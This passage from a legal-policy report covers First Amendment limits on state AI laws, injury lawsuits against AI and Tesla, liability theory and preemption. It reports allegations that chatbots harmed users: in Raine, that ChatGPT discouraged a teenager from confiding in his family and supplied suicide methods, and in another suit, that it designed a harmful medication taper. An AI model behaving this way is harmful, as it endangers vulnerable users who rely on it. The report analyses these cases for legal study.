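States have a stronger interest in protecting the people shown in sexual deepfakes, and the images add little to public debate. In *Casillas*, Minnesota's highest court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld the state's older law on real intimate images, though that law had limits that the nudification ban lacks.

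### Addictive feeds and NetChoice's record

California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed," one that recommends posts based on data about the user, without a parent's consent. NetChoice sued in November 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) left the feed rule in place but blocked some other parts, including a requirement that platforms publish how many minors used them. Judge Edward Davila could not see how publishing that number would reduce children's use. Even a requirement to disclose purely factual information can therefore fail if it does not serve the law's purpose.

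In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of that decision. It held that NetChoice could not challenge the feed rule on behalf of all its members, because whether a feed expresses a platform's own views depends on how its algorithm works. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately, and Davila (2026) denied their motions on August 5, 2026, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. The question Kagan left open in *Moody* matters most in this dispute, because a feed that only follows a child's clicks is the hardest kind to defend as editorial judgment. Similar reasoning could support rules on chatbot features designed to keep children talking, if a state regulates the feature and not the subject of the conversation.

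NetChoice has won most of its cases against state internet laws in trial courts, but less consistently on appeal. By the end of 2025, trial judges had blocked laws on age checks or parental consent for social media in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Ohio and Utah, while a judge in Tennessee had refused to block that state's law. Appeals courts let similar laws in Mississippi and Florida take effect while the cases continued. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in Mississippi, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In California, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted NetChoice a second injunction against a children's privacy and design law in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The Ninth Circuit heard the state's appeal in January 2026.

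The appeals courts became more receptive to the states after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to Texas's age checks for pornography sites and upheld them. NetChoice's wins also came mainly against laws that restricted people's access to other people's lawful posts, so they are weaker precedents for companies that object to rules about how they build a model.

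### Which AI rules are most exposed

| Duty | Example | Likely test | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish facts about a product | AB 2013 | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | In force; appeal undecided in late November 2026 |
| Publish a safety plan | California's and New York's frontier laws | Disputed | No known suit by July 2026; Ninth Circuit blocked comparable climate reports |
| Change a design feature | SB 976's feed rule | Intermediate scrutiny, if the feature is speech at all | In force |
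| Change or label what people or models say | AB 2839 | Strict scrutiny if the law targets a subject or viewpoint | Struck down |
| Ban a tool | Minnesota's nudification ban | Disputed | On hold for xAI during its appeal |

The laws most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge tell developers or users what to say about contested subjects. If judges treat a model's output as speech, a state that ordered chatbots to present one view of immigration would almost certainly lose in court. So would a state that ordered them to be politically neutral, since under *Moody* a government may not impose its own idea of balance. The Trump administration's campaign against ideological bias in AI faces the same limit. This may help explain why the FTC's proposal relies on the law against deception, as the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims.

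Court rulings on bans of AI tools are harder to predict. A tool that makes only illegal images has little First Amendment protection, but most image generators also make lawful images, and a broad ban restricts both. Privacy rules on training data face a related problem under *Sorrell*, which treated the sale and use of data for marketing as speech.

Laws that require developers to secure a model against theft or test it before release are among the least exposed to free speech challenges, because they regulate conduct and hardly affect speech. The risk is greater if the law also requires developers to publish the test results, which regulates speech. A state could reduce that risk by having developers report to an agency instead of the public, since under *Stolfi* the presumption of strict scrutiny applies to requirements to publish directly. But outside researchers could then check the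 reports only if the agency released them.

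## Injury lawsuits against AI companies as a source of safety rules

While AI companies make free speech arguments to stop states from regulating them, people who say an AI product injured them sue for damages. They can sue without an AI statute because tort liability, the duty to pay for injuries caused by carelessness or a defective product, comes mostly from each state's past court decisions. Federal law is also less likely to preempt tort liability than AI-specific state laws. For example, the draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have left the states' general laws in place.

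### How a damages award becomes a rule

A judgment orders one company to pay one plaintiff, but it also influences other companies, which can estimate what the same conduct would cost them. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic account of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbor. He reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. A company that expects courts to reason this way should take every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, even if no regulator has thought of it.

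A company can be liable for negligence even when it follows common practice in its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible device. Courts could apply the same reasoning to AI developers if none of them uses an available safeguard.

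The safety rules that injury lawsuits produce are often vague. A judge decides whether the law allows the claim, and a jury decides whether the company was at fault, usually without explaining which change would have been enough to avoid liability. Appeals judges give reasons, but most cases settle before reaching them. A settlement sets no precedent, and its terms are often secret.

### What the injured person has to prove

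A negligence claim has four parts, and AI makes most of them harder to prove.

| Part | What the plaintiff must show | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company had to take reasonable care toward people like the plaintiff | Courts have rarely decided what a developer owes to users, or to strangers whom users harm |
| Breach | The company took less care than a reasonable company would | Few settled standards exist, and the relevant tests and internal messages belong to the company |
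| Causation | The injury would not have happened otherwise, and was a foreseeable result | A person's own choice often comes between the model's answer and the injury |
| Damage | The plaintiff suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates | Courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss |

Causation is particularly hard to prove in suicide cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide, with some exceptions, as an independent act that breaks the causal link between someone else's carelessness and the death. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have the advantage of a full transcript of the conversation, but it cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

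A design-defect claim is about the product, so the plaintiff does not always have to prove that the company was careless. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes Florida's two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Florida judges a product by the technical knowledge available when the company made it.

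Ordinary buyers may not have clear expectations about a complicated system. In a March 2026 California case over a toddler's misuse of a Tesla, the court found that consumers had too little experience of such events to form safety expectations, according to a summary on NoticeRegistry (2026). The plaintiff had given up the alternative to the consumer-expectations test at trial, and lost.

The risk-utility test suits AI better, but it steers plaintiffs toward complaints about missing safeguards. Plaintiffs would find it very difficult to prove that a differently trained model would have answered one teenager differently without becoming worse for everyone else. They can much more easily show that a company could have checked users' ages, ended conversations about self-harm, or alerted parents. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to produce new features around a model than changes to the model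 itself.

### Speech and Section 230 as defenses

Companies can argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, or at least that words are not a product. Courts have long protected authors and publishers on these grounds. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones they had picked, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might also be a product. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it gives facts, but arguably resembles the charts when people rely on it as a tool.

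Section 230, which shields websites from liability for their users' posts, does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a housing website could be liable for discriminatory questions it wrote and required users to answer. A chatbot's developer supplies the system that composes the answers, so its claim to be only a host is weak. In a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated material.

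Character.AI, which lets users create chatbot characters, has a somewhat better Section 230 argument than most developers because another user may have written a character's personality, but the company's model still writes the replies. Section 230 does not protect a platform's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. No appeals court seems to have decided how Section 230 applies to a chatbot's answers.

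### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots, including one modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the company had made its chatbots seem human and offered them to children without adequate safeguards.

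In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. This Florida ruling left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death, but the case encouraged other families to sue.

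The families in this and several similar cases then settled on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered the evidence. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, dates Garcia's settlement to 2025, though court filings revealed it in January 2026.

While the cases were pending, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. The lawsuits were probably an important reason for these changes, but the company was also under pressure from state investigators and the FTC, which demanded information from seven chatbot companies in September 2025.

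### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had given him information about methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They later added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards before his death to keep people using the product. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had evaded its safeguards in breach of its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also invoked Section 230.

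On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls, including alerts when its systems detect signs that a teenager is in acute distress, and then it began estimating users' ages. Features like these are the easiest for plaintiffs to present as a reasonable alternative design. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires makers of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue.

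The Raine case does not appear to have reached a verdict, and other plaintiffs have kept suing. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit in which another mother blames the chatbot's design. The claims now go beyond mental health. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They may find it easier than the Raines to prove causation because they can point to specific instructions, but they would still have to show that she followed them.

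### Suits by state attorneys general

An attorney general normally sues under state consumer protection law rather than tort law. The state can seek penalties and a court order changing the product, often without having to prove that the product caused any particular injury.

Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker and its founders on January 8, 2026. By mid-October, no other state attorney general had sued them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarizes a joint court filing by the states. Several other states had investigated the company since Garcia's suit and suspected violations, including exposing minors to sexual content and letting chatbots pose as licensed professionals. They tried to negotiate safety terms with the company but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam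 Altman, according to CBS News.

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general asked that any sale require better age checks, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and a chance for users to delete their data. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) points out that the company's own restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. This is a serious weakness of safety changes that companies make under the pressure of a lawsuit, because nobody can enforce them unless a court order or a public settlement includes them.

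Oregon then announced that the states had obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' chats (Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*). In late November, 42 attorneys general jointly opposed the sale, which covered the histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform and promises that the buyer will not receive under-18 accounts or their data. That promise helps only children whose accounts show their real ages. The bankruptcy court plans to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

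Attorneys general can get much more from a company that is able to pay. In August 2026, 51 of them announced a proposed $17 billion settlement with Meta that would require major changes to Instagram and Facebook within months if a judge approves it (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026)). The case concerned social media, not AI chatbots, but it shows what a large group of states can negotiate without a new federal statute.

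### The verdict against Tesla

Juries have decided very few cases about injuries from AI. The largest award so far is over Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

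Her family and Angulo argued that the car should have kept Autopilot off on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their manufacturing and misrepresentation claims but let their design defect and failure to warn claims go to a jury (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* highlights the complaint about where Autopilot could be used, because Tesla let drivers use it on a two-lane street that it could not handle. It also notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party who had not chosen to rely on Autopilot.

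In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the victims' losses of about $129 million, which made its share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

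Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber of Commerce argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety systems, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage it from offering any. The accelerator argument is good, because a driver who overrides the system may crash even with better software. The argument about 2019 technology is weaker, because General Motors had sold cars since 2017 whose hands-free system used a camera to watch the driver and worked only on mapped highways.

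The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the award. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the losses, or roughly $130 million (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). A Florida state appeals court has already barred punitive damages in a suit over another Autopilot death (EVMagz).

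The verdict may have changed how Tesla handles lawsuits more than it changed Tesla's cars. In June 2026 the company settled a suit over a 2023 crash in Arizona, in which a car using its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, killed a pedestrian (Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled another suit over a car that hit a parked fire truck, avoiding a trial about Elon Musk's marketing claims (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). But Tesla had often settled lawsuits before the verdict too.

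Some of the changes to Autopilot have explanations other than lawsuits. Tesla began using the camera inside its cars to monitor drivers in 2021, four years before the verdict. It added more warnings in a 2023 recall after a federal safety investigation. In January 2026 it stopped including Autopilot as standard on new cars in the United States, shortly after a California administrative judge found the name misleading. Tesla also had a commercial reason, since it wanted buyers to pay for Full Self-Driving.

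### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors that affect which one gives a company better reasons to be careful.

1. **Who knows the risk.** Liability works better if the company knows more than a regulator about the danger and how to reduce it, because the company can then choose its own precautions.
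2. **Whether the company can pay.** A company that could lose at most its own assets has too little reason to prevent a harm larger than that.
3. **Whether the company can escape suit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, may each have lost too little to sue, or may discover the injury years later.
4. **Administrative cost.** Liability costs money mainly when someone is injured, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe companies too.

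Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative cost generally favor liability, and that the chance that injurers cannot pay or will escape suit favors regulation. The case for liability is fairly good for ordinary chatbot injuries, because the developer has the conversations and test results and a family can identify the company. It is weaker for a deepfake fraud made with a freely downloadable model, because the victim may never find out which model the criminal used. It is also weaker for a catastrophe, because even the developer does not know the probability and perhaps no company could pay for the harm. Shavell concluded that society should normally use both liability and regulation.

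Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why people with injury claims against an AI company may not be paid in full. The company filed with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its platform and some other assets, including a license for Disney, attracted bids of just over $52 million. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of the seller's debts, so people with injury claims have to share what is left with the other creditors. The company had already lost much of its value in 2024, when its founders returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

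The lawsuits were probably not the main reason for the bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). But in 2025 the company was spending $10 million a month on computing, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million (404 Media figures, cited in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026).

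### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $20 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Because the precaution costs less than the $50 million in expected harm it prevents, a developer that skips it is negligent under Hand's formula. Whether the precaution saves money for the developer depends on how much a court could make the developer pay.

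| What the developer can pay | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Worth $20 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | Breaks even |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | No |

The developer with $1 billion skips the precaution because bankruptcy limits its loss. The chance of escaping suit has a similar effect. If victims of the $10 billion developer collected only 40 percent of the time, its saving from the precaution would fall to $20 million, and at any lower rate it too would skip the precaution.

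The example leaves out some things that make companies more careful, such as managers' fear of losing their jobs or reputations. It also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. A regulator could order the precaution regardless of the developer's assets, but it would have to know that the precaution works.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a solution to the payment problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become disasters, even if the developer was not reckless. He would also treat some AI development as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers liable however careful they had been. Developers would have to carry insurance.

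In a hypothetical example, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer that can pay only $10 billion faces $1 million in expected damages. If the same flaw is likely to cause two smaller accidents first, a court could add $50 million to the damages in each. The developer would then bear the whole expected cost while it could still pay.

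To award the damages Weil proposes, a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and a flaw might cause the disaster without causing smaller accidents first. The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be valid, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not in the case. Weil's damages would mostly reflect the risk to such people. A judge also has to consider what a defendant can afford. Before the Tesla trial, Bloom let the company present evidence of the financial harm an award would do, because punitive damages should not bankrupt a defendant. Small developers would therefore be hard to deter this way, although they might take the same risks as large ones.

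Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, and insurers could demand safety measures before selling a policy. The United States already requires insurance for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor must carry $500 million in private coverage, and the whole industry shares the cost of a bigger accident up to roughly $16 billion. The same law limits the operators' liability, so they would not have to pay all the damages from the worst accidents.

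Insurers have little record of AI losses on which to base prices, and some have started to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance can also make a company less careful if its premium doesn't depend on what it does. Compulsory coverage seems most useful for moderate harms, where insurers can learn from claims. In the worked example, a $1 billion developer would need another $3 billion of coverage before the precaution became worthwhile, and its insurer would have to notice whether it took the precaution.

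### Whether liability makes products safer

The evidence that liability improves safety is weaker than the theory suggests. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky argued that liability often does little to make widely sold products safer, because bad publicity and regulation already push companies to be careful. The few statistical studies they reviewed, on products such as small aircraft and cars, had not found a clear effect on safety. They also estimated that for each dollar an injured person receives, the two sides and the courts spend about another dollar on the case.

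John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, arguing that a handful of studies could not show that liability has no effect, and that Polinsky and Shavell had too much faith in markets and regulators. They also objected to judging lawsuits only by their effect on accidents, since a lawsuit lets an injured person hold the responsible company to account. Their first point is statistically right, but it does not establish that liability works, and the cost estimate is a problem for small claims.

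A change in American law allowed a better test. Since 1994, manufacturers have generally not been liable for accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft before and after they passed this cutoff. The probability of an accident fell by about 14 percent once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Pilots and owners seem to have taken more care when they could not expect damages from the manufacturer.

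This result applies best where users control most of the risk, as when a company gives an AI agent access to its bank account. It applies much less to a 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot, or to people who, like Benavides Leon, were not using the product. The study also covered only aircraft that were already built, so it cannot show whether the prospect of liability leads manufacturers to design safer ones.

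Research on medical malpractice lawsuits is mixed. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over careless treatment but their family members could. They compared the two groups, and also looked at what changed when some base hospitals closed and patients moved to civilian hospitals, where everyone could sue. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order extra care that did not help.

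Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found the opposite for safety in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). After five states capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, preventable injuries in hospitals there rose compared with states that had not changed their laws. The two studies measured different things, and a rise in uncommon mistakes might not show up in overall results for patients.

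Doctors and aircraft makers also work under licensing and inspection, so these studies measure what liability adds to regulation. Most American AI developers face much less regulation, which leaves more room for lawsuits to improve safety. But without a regulator's records of accidents and inspections, it will be harder to tell whether lawsuits have that effect.

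## How closely court rulings follow technical facts about safety

Judges have ruled for and against AI laws without finding out whether the technology was dangerous. The table lists ten rulings on AI, recommendation algorithms and net neutrality, and the ground for each. The last two concern Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Defense Department excluded the company from its systems in March 2026 as a "supply chain risk."

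| Law or decision | Safety or other aim | Who won | Deciding ground | Did a technical finding matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's nudification ban (trial court, 2026) | Protect people from fake nude images | The state, until an appeals court suspended the ban without giving reasons | Delay | No |
| California's training-data law, AB 2013 (2026) | Inform people who choose AI models | The state, so far | Speech | No; the judge had too little evidence on whether the law asked for too much |
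| California's election deepfake law, AB 2839 (2025) | Protect voters from deception | The challengers | Speech | No |
| California's addictive-feed law, SB 976 (2025) | Protect children | The state, mostly | Speech | Yes, on how feed algorithms work |
| FCC's repeal of net neutrality and ban on state rules (2019) | Encourage investment | The FCC on the repeal, the states on the ban | Authority | Yes, on public safety |
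| California's net neutrality law (2022) | Equal treatment of internet traffic | The state | Authority | No |
| New York's broadband price cap (2024) | Affordable internet access | The state | Authority | No |
| FCC's restored net neutrality rules (2025) | Equal treatment of internet traffic | The industry | Authority | Yes, on how broadband works |
| Exclusion of Anthropic under a 2010 law (August 2026) | Protect military systems from sabotage | Anthropic | Motive and authority | Somewhat, on access to delivered models |
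| Exclusion of Anthropic under a 2018 law (September 2026) | Protect government systems from manipulation | The Defense Department | Authority | Somewhat, on how Anthropic trains new versions |

Technical facts played a part in five of the ten rulings, but usually because a judge needed them to answer a legal question. The Ninth Circuit considered how feed algorithms work because that affects whether a feed is a platform's own speech. It did not have to decide which designs harm children most. The Sixth Circuit looked at what broadband does for customers solely to decide which part of the Communications Act covers it. *Mozilla* was the only ruling in which judges faulted an agency for ignoring whether its decision put people in danger.

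When a company argues that federal law overrides a state's safety rule, the judge mainly compares the two laws, and it may not matter whether the rule saves lives. Nuclear power and prescription drugs are good examples because Congress regulated both in detail and the Supreme Court has ruled on each several times.

### Nuclear power: a ban that depended on its purpose

Congress gave the federal government control over radiation safety at nuclear plants, but states kept their traditional power over economic questions, such as whether they need a new plant and what customers pay for electricity. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste, and two utilities sued.

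In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety, so a state moratorium on new nuclear plants based on safety concerns would be invalid. But California said it had adopted its moratorium for economic reasons. If plants had nowhere to send their spent fuel, their storage pools would fill up and they might have to shut down, at great cost to customers. The justices accepted this explanation and upheld the law. They refused to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons.

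California's ban on the reactors would therefore have been unlawful if the state had said it was worried about radiation. No court had to decide whether the nuclear waste was dangerous. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state should be free to refuse nuclear plants for safety reasons too.

A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar a $10 million punitive award against the owner of an Oklahoma plant where plutonium had contaminated a worker. Oklahoma could not set radiation rules for the plant, but a jury applying Oklahoma law could punish its owner for poor safety. The majority admitted some tension between the two positions and attributed it to Congress, which had assumed that injured people could still sue under state law.

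The question of motive came up again in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining since the 1980s, and a company wanted to mine a very large deposit there. Federal law regulates the milling of uranium ore and the storage of the radioactive waste, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia's real purpose was to prevent the radiation hazards of milling and storage, and that the ban was therefore invalid under the 1983 decision.

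The justices ruled for Virginia by six votes to three, without a majority opinion. Justice Gorsuch and two others thought judges should not search for legislators' motives. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others thought it was enough that mining lay outside the field of federal regulation. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, objected that a state could now regulate radiation safety indirectly by banning an earlier step in the process. The National Research Council had reported in 2011 that Virginia would face "steep hurdles" before it could mine and process uranium safely, but the outcome did not depend on whether the report was right.

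If Congress reserved the safety of AI models to a federal agency in the same way, states would have an incentive to give economic or consumer-protection reasons for their AI laws. The 1983 decision suggests that judges would often accept those reasons, unless Congress expressly banned such laws regardless of their purpose.

### Drugs: different results for brand-name and generic versions

In *Wyeth v. Levine*, a clinic had given Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, an anti-nausea drug by a risky method of injection. The drug got into an artery, and doctors had to amputate her right forearm. A jury decided that the label should have warned more strongly against the method. Wyeth, the drug's maker, argued that it could not change a label the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The Supreme Court disagreed, because federal regulations let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a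 warning first and get approval afterward. The Court gave no weight to the FDA's opinion on preemption.

Two years later the Court decided *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken a generic stomach drug for years and developed a severe disorder that causes involuntary movements. They too claimed that the label's warnings were inadequate. But federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name version, so its makers could not have added a warning on their own. The justices held, five to four, that federal law overrode the women's claims. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, conceded that from the women's perspective "finding pre-emption here but not in *Wyeth* makes little sense."

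Patients who took the brand-name version of the women's drug could still sue its manufacturer over the label, a difference that neither the chemical nor the makers' carelessness explains. Pharmacists at the time filled about three quarters of prescriptions with generics, often because state law or insurers encouraged it, so many patients lost the right to sue without making any choice. The FDA proposed in 2013 to let generic makers update their own labels, which would have removed the basis for the ruling, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

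A federal AI statute could create a similar gap. If it specified exactly which warnings or safeguards a developer must use, people injured because the developer omitted others might be unable to sue. If it set a minimum and let developers do more, their claims would probably survive, as Levine's did.

### Mozilla: a court that asked about public safety

In the summer of 2018, Verizon slowed the data connection of a device belonging to firefighters from Santa Clara County, California, so much that it interfered with their work helping to fight the Mendocino Complex fire. *Firefighters join Mozilla in net neutrality fight, citing 'public safety'* (Youn, 2019) describes the fire officials' emails about the slowdown. When they complained, Verizon told them to buy a more expensive plan, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

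The FCC had voted to repeal net neutrality the previous December. The county joined the challenge to the repeal and argued that the agency had a duty to consider public safety. Federal law has listed "safety of life and property" among the FCC's purposes since 1937. The judges agreed that the FCC had ignored this duty. *Mozilla v. FCC equals Reversal of Title II Net Neutrality Regulations* quotes a passage in which they called the agency's "disregard of its duty to analyze the impact" on public safety arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons.

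The court did not cancel the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules on public safety grounds. Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019) lists public safety among three issues that the court sent back for further consideration, along with providers' access to utility poles and a subsidy program for low-income customers. The judges also did not find that the rules would have helped the firefighters whose connection Verizon slowed. It is doubtful that they would have, because Verizon slowed the connection after the firefighters used up their plan's data allowance, and the rules were aimed mainly at providers that treat some websites or services worse than others.

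In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on these issues, including whether governments had better tools than Title II for protecting emergency communications. On October 27 it voted three to two to keep the repeal unchanged, finding "no basis to alter" its conclusions (Orrick's *Divided FCC says net neutrality reversal won't hurt public safety* (2020)). The majority also found that the repeal promotes public safety, Light Reading (2020) reported. Starks pointed to how much Americans had come to depend on broadband during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks, Dissenting*).

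The ruling made the FCC explain its decision but did not change the outcome. In this kind of review, judges check whether an agency considered the relevant problem and gave reasons, and they usually leave the choice to the agency. California's legislature dealt with the firefighters' problem more directly in 2019, when it barred mobile providers from slowing emergency agencies' connections during a declared emergency.

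### How judges handle technical evidence

Technical evidence matters most at trial. In the case over Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the jury had to consider whether a different design would have prevented the crash. Before a jury hears an expert, a federal judge must decide whether the expert's methods are reliable enough. The standard comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), brought by two children with serious birth defects whose mothers had taken an anti-nausea drug while pregnant. Federal courts had often asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. The Supreme Court told judges to consider several questions:

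1. Can researchers test the theory, and have they done so?
2. Have other specialists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
3. How often does the method give a wrong answer?
4. Are there standards for how to apply it?
5. Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

These questions are hard to answer for AI. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are new, developers run some of them privately, and nobody knows how often they miss a danger. An expert who gave a jury the probability of an AI catastrophe would have particular trouble with the third question.

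Chief Justice William Rehnquist feared that *Daubert* would turn judges into "amateur scientists," and the best-known survey on the subject suggests that many were unprepared for that role. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, surveyed 400 state trial judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported screening expert evidence, but only 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4 percent clearly understood error rates. The survey is old, and judges in a real case have briefs from both sides to help them. But in a 2019 experiment by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera, varying the reliability and validity of the psychological test behind an expert's testimony did not affect the decisions of judges, lawyers or mock jurors.

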